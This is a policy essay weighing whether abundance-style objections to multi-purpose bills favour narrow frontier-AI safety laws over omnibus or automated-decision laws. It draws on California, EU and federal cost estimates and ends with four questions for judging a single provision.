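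Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) did the analysis for the agency in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*. In its review, the California Department of Finance (2024) put the direct cost of the whole package at $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of about $1 billion a year over ten years. It estimated that between 13,000 and 52,000 businesses would be covered. The state's own cost was $44,625 once and $66,035 a year afterward.

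The estimate for the automated-decision rules alone fell by nine-tenths in ten months:

| Estimate | Businesses covered | First-year cost | Average per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, preliminary | 52,326 at most | $1.43 billion | About $27,400 |
| August 2024, formal assessment | Not given separately | $834 million | Unknown |
| May 2025, after the rules were cut | 5,233 | $143 million | About $27,300 |

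The July figures come from the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic Assessment* (2024), which treated every business under the state's privacy law as covered to get an upper limit. CalMatters reported the fall from $834 million to $143 million, which followed pressure from business groups, legislators and Governor Newsom. The agency's board had narrowed the rules to tools that replace human judgment and removed insurance and criminal justice from the decisions they cover. Jennifer Urban, who chaired the board, called the new draft "cut to the bone," according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025).

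The agency's estimates give almost the same average cost per business in July 2024 and May 2025. The agency therefore seems to have lowered its total estimate because it expected the rules to reach a tenth as many businesses, not because it expected each one to spend less. It also made the duties lighter, for example by deleting a requirement that companies send a notice after an unfavorable decision, but the average doesn't appear to reflect this.

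The count of 5,233 is a weak point. The California Privacy Protection Agency assumed that 10 percent of businesses would have to comply, relying on its own "knowledge and expertise," according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. If the true share is 20 percent, the cost doubles.

The agency expects the automated-decision rules to cost $448 million over ten years, or about $8,600 a year for each business covered, which is close to the hypothetical $10,000 in the example above. The rules account for 9 percent of the package's ten-year cost of $4.8 billion, while the cybersecurity audits account for 71 percent. Quoting the cost of the whole package as the cost of regulating AI overstates it about elevenfold.

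The audit figures also show that N and c aren't independent. In July 2024 the agency considered raising the revenue threshold for audits from about $28 million to $100 million. This would have excused 71 percent of the businesses but saved only 47 percent of the cost, because the smaller firms would have paid an average of about $55,000 each and the larger ones about $146,000. Exempting small firms can still be worthwhile, since they are less able to afford an audit.

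Critics thought the agency's estimates were too low. In an analysis published by the California Chamber of Commerce, CMC (2024) pointed out that the estimates covered only wages and payments to contractors. They left out how businesses and consumers might respond, such as a company giving up a useful tool to avoid the rules. The chamber opposed the rules, but the omission is real and may be the most important one for abundance arguments.

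Even so, as a rough comparison, to match the $143 million, eight frontier developers would each have to spend about $18 million in a year complying with SB 53. The bill adds modestly to their work, so it probably costs each of them much less.

### The disputed figures for Europe

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated what the EU's AI Act would cost companies. The European Commission commissioned the study. The researchers based their estimates on the time staff would spend on five requirements, such as keeping records and arranging human oversight. They found that complying could add 17 percent to the cost of an AI system if the company had none of the required practices in place.

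A much larger estimate soon spread from Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), a reply from the institute that led the original study, argues that he had probably applied the 17 percent to all investment in AI. The main duties cover only high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10 percent of the total and the Commission put at 5 to 15 percent. If high-risk systems attract a matching share of investment, the €31 billion falls to between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion. It falls further for every company that already tests its systems or keeps good records.

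Mueller also estimated that a small or medium-sized business deploying a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. CEPS traced this figure to the cost of a quality management system, a company's formal procedures for checking that its products meet the rules. Setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it would cost €71,400 a year. But the act requires such a system only from providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI, so most deployers would not have to pay for one.

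The official estimate erred in the other direction. Commission staff left the cost of quality management out of their impact assessment because they believed most AI companies already had it, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). A start-up without a quality management system would have to pay for one. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece from the industry side, cites a 2025 figure of €300,000 a year, including more than €200,000 for certification. The figure comes from the German AI Association, which represents companies that would have to pay.

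All the 2021 estimates predate the act's rules on general-purpose models, so they can't show whether the frontier part of the act costs more or less than the part on high-risk uses.

### When bundling changes the cost

Suppose a bank must comply with three AI laws. Each requires a list of the software the law covers, which costs $20,000 in staff time, and a notice to customers, which costs $5,000. If the laws define AI differently, the bank must make three lists and three notices, for a total of $75,000. If they share one definition, it makes one list and spends $35,000. If it can also combine the notices, it spends $25,000.

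The saving comes from the shared definition and the combined notice, which legislators can also achieve with three separate bills that use the same wording. Bundling helps only because the people drafting a single bill are more likely to notice conflicting definitions, though they can still lose the saving by defining AI three ways.

California's privacy agency found several such savings while cutting its rules. A business can merge its notice about automated decisions with the privacy notice it already gives when it collects data. This also helps customers, since people who receive too many notices stop reading them. A business can reuse a risk assessment it wrote for another state's law, adding whatever California requires. The agency also took its definition of housing from the state's existing discrimination rules.

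A single regulator can save money too. Connecticut's fiscal office expected seven new employees to cover five subjects, while California's Justice Department wanted eight for the July version of SB 53 alone. The states differ in size and their laws impose different duties, so this is only weak evidence that one office can handle several subjects without a separate staff for each. The European Commission's *Digital package* similarly proposed that the AI Office supervise AI on very large platforms and search engines, so that the Commission could coordinate its enforcement of the AI Act and the EU's platform law.

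Overlapping laws also add to costs in Europe. In *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), European AI Forum complained on behalf of start-ups and small companies about overlapping transparency duties, duplicate assessments and uneven enforcement among member states. The European Commission estimated in *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) that its proposals could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers data and cybersecurity law as well as AI, so the AI share is unknown.

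Some savings come from removing protections and are easy to mistake for efficiency gains. Skiotytė's study for the European Parliament, *A Digital Omnibus*, separates administrative simplification from changes to safeguards. Most of the fall in the estimated cost of California's automated-decision rules comes from changes to safeguards. Merging notices does consumers little harm, but a worker whose employer is no longer covered loses the right to opt out or appeal.

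A state can't remove all the duplication by itself. The industry's main worry about SB 53 was inconsistent or repeated rules across jurisdictions, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. SB 53 reduces this problem a little by overriding local rules on frontier models and by letting the Office of Emergency Services designate suitable federal incident-reporting rules that developers can follow instead of California's. The conflict remains for automated decisions, where an employer in both California and Colorado must either classify its tools separately under each state's law or apply Colorado's broader definition everywhere.

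### The harm each law prevents

Judging whether a cheaper law is better requires counting the harm each law prevents, which is much harder than counting costs. California's privacy agency expects its package to bring $282 billion in benefits over ten years, all of it from avoided cybercrime, which it credits to the audits and risk assessments. Its analysis shows a $448 million cost for the automated-decision rules but no dollar benefit, because the agency listed less discrimination among their benefits without putting a value on it.

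The cybercrime figure is uncertain. The agency's preliminary estimate assumed that the rules would prevent 10 percent of certain cybercrimes. The agency later raised its ten-year total from $186 billion to $282 billion, even though it had by then made the audits less demanding and given companies up to three more years to begin them. When the Department of Finance reviewed the earlier version, it asked why the agency expected such large effects on investment in the state.

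For frontier-safety laws, the main benefit is a lower chance of a rare disaster. The $40 million law in the earlier example would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points, say from 0.10 percent to 0.06 percent. No one can observe a change that small, because most years would pass without a catastrophe whether or not the law worked. Any estimate therefore has to rely on expert judgment about events that have never happened.

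Automated decisions cause harm often enough that researchers can count the cases, at least when companies keep and share the data. The $200 million law would pay for itself by preventing 40,000 wrongful rejections a year, if each costs the applicant $5,000. Researchers could check the number of rejections against real records, but the $5,000 is harder to defend because it has to cover both the cost of finding another apartment and the injury of losing the first one because of race.

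## Whether abundance reasoning favors narrow frontier rules

Since nobody can yet weigh frontier-safety laws against automated-decision laws by their costs and benefits, a legislator might look to the everything-bagel complaint for a simpler way to choose. The argument would go like this:

1. Adding many aims to a law tends to defeat its main aim.
2. Omnibus AI bills have many aims.
3. Frontier-safety laws have only one.
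4. Therefore, anyone who accepts the everything-bagel complaint should prefer frontier-safety laws.

The conclusion that frontier-safety laws are preferable is incomplete without the alternative they are being compared to. The argument is at least valid in outline if the alternative is an omnibus bill, but it needs another premise if the alternative is a law on automated decisions, because none of the current premises is about such laws.

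### How well the premises hold up

Added aims sometimes defeat a law's main aim, but less regularly than the argument requires. When Connecticut's 2025 bill failed, several uncontroversial provisions failed with it, and a dispute over general-purpose models nearly kept the EU's AI Act from passing. But Connecticut's 2026 bill gained subjects on the day the Senate passed it, while SB 1047 and Colorado's 2024 law failed with almost no surplus aims. A weaker premise is more accurate, namely that an added aim endangers the main one when both need the same approval and someone who can block it objects to the addition.

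People also disagree about what counts as overloading. Fortune (2024) reported that SB 1047's drafters thought they had chosen a fairly simple, narrow target. The day after the veto, Dean Ball called the bill sweeping and said it was "biting off more than it could chew" in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*. Both descriptions are fair, because the bill had mostly one aim but used many instruments to pursue it.

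Ball's criticism of SB 1047 is that its provisions got uneven attention. He observed that only the liability rules got much public debate, while the significant requirement that data centers check their customers got almost none. Legislators who spend all their time on one provision may pass the others without examining them. That can happen in a single-purpose bill too, so Ball suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency, even though all three serve the same aim.

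A provision in an omnibus bill isn't always surplus just because it could have been a separate bill. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act included text from an older bipartisan bill that would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The center could exist without the draft's audits of frontier models, but the audits needed an agency to license the auditors, and the draft gave the center that job. Deciding whether a provision is separable therefore requires asking both whether it needs the rest of the bill and whether the rest of the bill needs it.

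Much of the June draft had no such connection. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), a lawyer who studies the risks of advanced AI, listed five of its 45 sections as noteworthy for catastrophic risk and set most of the others aside as irrelevant to that concern. For a reader with his priorities, the draft was heavily overloaded. Yet he opposed passing it as written because it would broadly preempt state laws, and the sections on schools and labor statistics played no part in his objection.

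The premise that frontier-safety laws have a single aim is nearly true of New York's and Illinois's laws. On a strict count, California's SB 53 has two aims, safety and industrial policy. Its safety duties were added to a bill that already contained CalCompute and whistleblower protections. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), Senator Scott Wiener called those earlier provisions the least controversial pieces of SB 1047. CalCompute still came first in the subject line of the July 2025 committee analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). After the bill passed, Wiener's office described CalCompute as "an industrial policy for AI" that would serve startups and researchers.

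Regulating frontier models does not guarantee a single purpose either, because drafters decide how many aims a bill has, whatever its main subject. The June draft put its frontier duties in one of its four titles, and the EU put stronger duties in a much broader act.

Someone who accepts the everything-bagel complaint has a reason to prefer a bill limited to frontier safety over an omnibus bill with the same frontier duties, unless the added provisions gain more support than they lose.

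### Focus doesn't make a restraint worthwhile

Klein was writing about things the government wanted built, whereas a safety law restrains companies that are already building. An abundance advocate who thinks the restraint is a mistake might be glad if extra goals caused the law to fail.

Focus helps a law achieve its aim, which is good only if the aim is good. A city ordinance that only banned buildings of more than two stories, with no child-care conditions or climate plan attached, would be focused and easy to enforce, but supporters of the abundance agenda would want to repeal it. To show that SB 53 is worth having, its defenders therefore need evidence about catastrophic risk and about how much the law's duties reduce it.

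They can reply that a safety law also builds a government that understands the technology. Bullock thinks AI could have very serious effects on national security within ten years, possibly within two. If so, regulators may need to intervene heavily, and he argues that only the federal government has the expertise and resources to do it. Since an agency can't acquire those in a few months, he wants Congress to start now.

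Illinois's new audits are an example of what worries Bullock. The law requires auditors to be competent and to follow generally accepted standards, but it doesn't explicitly empower any agency to define those requirements. Each developer pays its own auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing developers as little trouble as possible. A federal office could license auditors, revoke their licenses and write rules on conflicts of interest. He thinks California has a similar weakness because xAI can comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework that gives only a cursory description of its practices. If Bullock is right about the risk, both laws focus on the right problem, but the states lack the means to make companies do the work well.

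Defenders can also point out that government may restrain AI companies without any new law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. The department lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Bullock expects more of this improvisation if Congress does nothing. Without a frontier-safety law, companies may therefore face unpredictable restraints rather than none, and a company planning a product would have reason to prefer published rules.

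That is a good argument for having some statute, but a weaker one for any particular duty. A statute also might not end the improvisation. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are meant to replace other federal action against imminent catastrophic risks, but an official could presumably still act by citing a different reason, such as export control.

### A law on discrimination can be just as focused

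Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind the automated-decision bill AB 1018, has made one of the clearest statements of the everything-bagel complaint about AI laws. She said that a law that goes too broad may lose its focus, and that California prefers to legislate step by step. When Gross reported her remarks in *California v Colorado*, the Assembly had just passed two of her bills, which kept children's use of chatbots separate from automated decisions, as Klein would advise.

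AB 1018 has one main purpose, which is to keep software from making unfair decisions about people. If having one purpose counts in favor of SB 53, it counts in favor of AB 1018 too. The everything-bagel complaint is a reason to split bills up, but legislators can't use it to decide which of the resulting bills matters more.

People who prefer frontier rules usually give other reasons. Ball argued that rules on the use of AI spread. Legislators say they will regulate only "high stakes" decisions, he wrote, but the phrase ends up meaning practically everything valuable. His example was an order from Governor Newsom that required companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI. He feared that governments would become preoccupied with assessing every new use of AI, whether or not it did any good.

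Cost is a serious worry, and California's own estimates for its automated-decision rules show how fast the total grows with the number of businesses covered. But the worry is about how many businesses a law covers and how heavily it burdens each one. A frontier-safety law costs little in total largely because there are so few frontier developers.

Others who worry about innovation prefer the opposite division. Matt Perault is the head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that lobbied against SB 1047. He wants government to regulate how people use AI but not how companies build it, according to the summary of ITIF's podcast episode *The Case for Smarter AI Regulation, With Matt Perault* (2025), which lists Klein and Thompson's book among the works mentioned. He is concerned about startups, which can't afford the lawyers that large companies have.

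SB 53 partly meets that concern by reserving most of its duties for large developers. Even so, Ball and Perault disagree about whether rules on how AI is used threaten companies' freedom to innovate or help protect it, though both want to preserve that freedom. Counting a law's purposes can't settle their disagreement, because a law on AI use and a law on frontier development can each have a single purpose.

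### The cause left behind

Splitting a bill can also keep its less popular half from passing. Civil-rights groups and unions might get their provisions through as part of a frontier-safety bill that others badly want, but once that bill passes alone, they have nothing left to bargain with.

Critics on the left raised a version of this objection before SB 1047 reached the governor. 48 Hills' *Wiener wants to regulate AI* (2024) asked how the about half a million Californians who drive for a living would survive if robots replaced them. It criticized Wiener for wanting to work with AI companies on safety but not being willing to discuss taxing their profits. Later that year, eight California members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, partly because it largely ignored harms such as discrimination, deepfakes and workplace displacement. Wiener called this a "bad-faith whataboutism," according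 to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, which also noted that California already had laws against deceptive AI in elections, nonconsensual deepfakes and employment discrimination.

After the veto, some supporters of SB 1047 considered the opposite strategy, an omnibus bill that would add the concerns of unions, actors and AI ethicists. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast popular with people worried about catastrophic risk, asked whether they should join a "popular front" for such a bill. That alliance had already begun to form when Encode Justice, one of SB 1047's sponsors, recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union to support SB 1047, including some who dismissed the risk of catastrophe. Ball urged the safety movement not to do this, because he thought it would turn into a general campaign against technology.

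The two sides have different interests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frontier bill has a 50 percent chance of passing alone, a discrimination bill has a 20 percent chance, and a bill combining them has a 30 percent chance. If each half is worth 10 units of public benefit, the two separate bills have a total expected value of 5 + 2 = 7, while the combined bill has an expected value of 0.3 × 20 = 6. Splitting is better overall, but people who care only about discrimination would prefer the combined bill, which gives them an expected 3 units instead of 2. If the combined bill's chance rose to 40 percent, its expected value would be 8, and bundling would be better for the public too.

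Legislators can't know these probabilities, but the recent record gives some idea of them. California chose narrow bills, and SB 53 became law in the same month that AB 1018 stalled, as the objection predicts. But a combined bill might not have saved AB 1018. A group has leverage only over a bill that needs its support, and the frontier bills in California and Illinois passed easily. The governors were harder to win over than the legislatures, and heavy duties on automated decisions were among the things they most disliked.

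The workforce title of the June draft in Congress also failed to win labor's support. The Washington Examiner reported opposition from labor groups as well as from industry and civil society.

The objection is stronger when the frontier bill preempts state law. If Congress passes only frontier duties and leaves the states free to legislate, campaigners on discrimination are no worse off, because they can still seek laws in California or Colorado. A bill that also blocked state laws on other subjects would take away that option and give them nothing in return. Bullock makes this point about child-safety groups. He sees no political sense in overriding laws they support in exchange for a bill with good frontier provisions and nothing for children.

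### Patchworks and regulatory debt

A legislature that avoids everything-bagel bills for years will end up with many small laws. Ryan Thompson, a technology lawyer whom Gross interviewed, said that one broad law gives everyone the same vocabulary and a cohesive set of obligations, but narrower laws can be clearer about particular subjects.

Even laws on a single subject can differ in which companies they cover. In 2025, the Reason Foundation compared definitions in several frontier AI bills. California's SB 53 used computing power and revenue. A Michigan bill covered any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, regardless of computing power. A company that built twenty specialized models for $5 million each would have had duties under the Michigan bill, but none under SB 53 if every model stayed below 10^26 operations.

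This kind of patchwork comes from having many legislatures. Fifty omnibus acts with fifty definitions of AI would be at least as hard to follow as fifty frontier-safety laws. The Reason Foundation suggested that states align their definitions with the same national and international standards, and Illinois and New York have since adopted terms close to California's. Wiener agreed on the podcast that fifty different sets of rules would not be ideal and thought states should work together to make their rules consistent.

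A deeper version of the objection concerns the existing laws that new laws build on. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) say that governments build up "regulatory debt" when they rely on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing laws suited to the new technology. They adapt the idea from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared hasty code to a loan. Hasty code lets a team deliver a product sooner, but every later feature takes more work because it builds on that code, and eventually the team has to stop and rebuild.

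Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the export controls on Fable 5 as one example. Another is a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. They answer that FINRA works only because it enforces nearly a century of securities law under the supervision of a government agency. AI has no equivalent body of law, and Congress never dealt properly with the markets AI depends on, such as cloud computing, search engines and the trade in personal data. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that laws for a few frontier companies "may be necessary today" but consider them "wholly incomplete". They propose a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

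By their definition, a statute like SB 53 adds little debt, since legislators wrote it for the technology it regulates. They object to what frontier-safety laws leave out. They think any move to regulate AI should also begin to repair the older problems, which means giving it more than one goal. This view directly challenges the everything-bagel complaint.

Under Tinbergen's rule, an agency can have several goals without being an everything bagel, as long as it has a separate power for each. A body that could order safety tests, enforce data rules and police competition would meet that condition. Getting such an agency through Congress is harder, because the bill would have to pass as a whole, over the opposition of everyone who disliked any of its powers. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, in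 response to proposals much weaker than this one. Wiener noted in 2025 that California had passed laws on data privacy and net neutrality in 2018, and that Congress still had not passed either kind of law.

Cunningham himself thought some technical debt was reasonable, because having a working product sooner can be worth having messier code later. Congress could likewise pass a frontier-safety law first and build the agency afterward, provided the first law used definitions the agency could keep and created an office it could absorb. But Congress might never return to finish the work, since a legislature that seldom removes old requirements will not easily rebuild its technology laws.

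### Two arguments that go further

Some people think abundance reasoning counts against both broad AI laws and narrow frontier rules. Kevin Frazier's objection to procedure, for example, applied equally to Colorado's law and New York's frontier bill. The Cicero Institute, which favors deregulation, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Klein and Thompson. Its *Rejecting AI Planning* criticizes state bills that demand algorithm audits or try to prevent bias in advance, and is equally critical of rules based on "speculative worst-case scenarios". It argues that no central authority can know enough to plan for a technology that changes so fast, and that large companies will capture any regulator and use it against smaller rivals.

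The institute proposes targeting specific, demonstrable harms instead. Yet its model bill, the AI Innovation and Child Protection Act, combines many measures. It would direct state agencies to adopt AI, restrict new regulations, outlaw AI-made sexual images of children, forbid AI moderation that discriminates between political views, shield developers from liability for other people's misuse and override local rules. Almost all of these parts could be passed separately. The institute evidently does not object to multi-purpose bills, provided they leave companies freer overall.

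Demonstrable harm is also a hard standard to apply evenly. It would seem to favor rules on discrimination, over which tenants and job applicants have already sued, over rules on catastrophes that haven't happened. Yet the institute rejects bias audits, one of the few ways to demonstrate discrimination. For catastrophic risk, waiting for proof could mean waiting until the disaster happens. Even while vetoing SB 1047, Newsom wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

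Some people who favor light regulation still want some rules. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees an opening for light-touch rules that address core concerns and could survive a veto by President Trump. This argument is about how much to regulate, so it could support a modest law that is either narrow or multi-purpose.

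Bullock is at the other extreme and thinks catastrophic risk is urgent enough to come first. He calls federal legislation on the national security risks of the most advanced AI "an urgent necessity". The Center for American Progress, a liberal group with many other causes, has come close to this position on one danger. Its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* describes the threat from AI systems that carry out AI research as significant and time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively.

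If they are right, there is a strong case for passing frontier rules before other AI laws. A wrongful rejection by a landlord is a real injury, but a court can compensate the applicant, and legislators can fix a bad rule the following year. They may not get a second chance after a catastrophe. But this argument is about which harm is worse and more pressing, so it would favor frontier rules even inside an omnibus bill. Bullock would happily have supported something like the 45-section June draft with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

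The everything-bagel complaint becomes useful once someone has decided which problem matters most. Yglesias argued, in the case of chip factories, that other causes have to give way to a vital one. By the same reasoning, people who believe that frontier AI could kill thousands should be willing to drop a computing cluster or a jobs program from their bill if it loses votes, and equally willing to add one if it gains votes. People who rank discrimination first can likewise drop the chatbot rules from an automated-decision bill.

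### Four questions for a provision

Because the complaint works better on single provisions than on whole categories of law, legislators could put four questions to anything that someone wants to add to a bill:

1. Does it serve the bill's main aim?
2. Is it separable, so that it would work as well if enacted alone?
3. Does it share a gate with the rest, so that trouble with it could hold up the other provisions?
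4. Would the bill pass without it?

A provision that serves the bill's main aim and can't be separated from it belongs in the bill. A separable provision that doesn't serve that aim should go, unless the bill would fail without it. How much harm it could do by staying depends on the gates it shares with other provisions. Every provision shares the vote on final passage, so one that attracts powerful opponents can endanger the whole bill. A provision can also do harm if the other duties have to wait for its rules or its start date.

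| | CalCompute in SB 53 | AI layoff notices in the June draft | Preemption in the federal frontier bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the main aim? | Partly | No | Only indirectly |
| Separable? | Yes | Yes | Only if it is broader than the federal duties |
| Shares a gate? | Final passage only | Final passage, with more committees | Final passage, where it is the main dispute |
| Would the bill pass without it? | Probably | Probably no harder | Probably not under President Trump |

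CalCompute serves safety only partly, by giving outside researchers the means to study large models. It also requires a separate appropriation, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. The legislature hadn't made one by May 2026, according to California Compute, a website about the project, although the safety duties had been in force for months. SB 53 could also have lost eight of its 29 supporters in the Senate and still had a majority of the chamber's 40 members. CalCompute therefore didn't harm the bill, which probably would have passed without it.

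The everything-bagel complaint applies much better to building CalCompute than to including it in SB 53. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who co-hosted the podcast with Wiener, asked how California would keep the project from ending up like its much-delayed high-speed rail line. Wiener admitted that California has a way of "erecting unnecessary obstacles" and said the funding still had to be worked out, but he thought creating the program would at least be a start. If the state ever builds the cluster, the equity goals already in the statute are the kind Klein would want it to examine.

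The layoff notices are the easiest of the three to judge. They do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, and they would work just as well in a separate labor law. They wouldn't have delayed the frontier duties after the bill passed. But the workforce title gave more committees a claim to jurisdiction over the bill without winning labor's support, so the sponsors lost little by cutting it.

That verdict depends on the draft having a main aim. Connecticut's SB 5 also requires layoff notices, but it has no single aim that they could serve or obstruct. For a bill like that, only the questions about gates and votes help much. Connecticut's notices do well on both, since they have their own start date and employers add the statement to a form they already file. They would still disappoint 48 Hills, because knowing that a robot caused the layoff doesn't help a driver pay the rent.

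Preemption is the hardest case. Displacing state laws doesn't make any model safer, although a single standard could let developers focus on one set of duties. Whether preemption can be separated from the rest of a bill depends on its scope. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act preempts state law only on the subjects the bill itself regulates, and the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as its targets. That clause makes sense only alongside the federal duties that would replace the state ones. Bullock called such one-to-one preemption "a very reasonable compromise" when he criticized the June draft.

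The June draft's clause went much further. It covered state laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model, and Bullock expected courts to look at what a law does in practice rather than at its wording. On that reading, the clause would almost certainly have displaced Texas's AI act, Colorado's new law on automated decisions and some of California's privacy rules. It might also have displaced laws that protect children from chatbots, if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. The draft had no federal rules to replace most of these laws. This part of the clause could have been separated from the frontier duties, did not advance their aim and provoked most of the opposition.

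A federal bill may still need some preemption to pass. Representative Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before Trahan agreed to it in exchange for the safety duties. Without preemption, Obernolte would have had little reason to sponsor the bill, and Trump would have had less reason to sign it. The answers to the four questions therefore favor preemption that covers the same ground as the federal duties and no more. They don't show whether the federal duties are strong enough to justify giving up the state duties, which California, New York and Illinois could otherwise keep strengthening as models improve.
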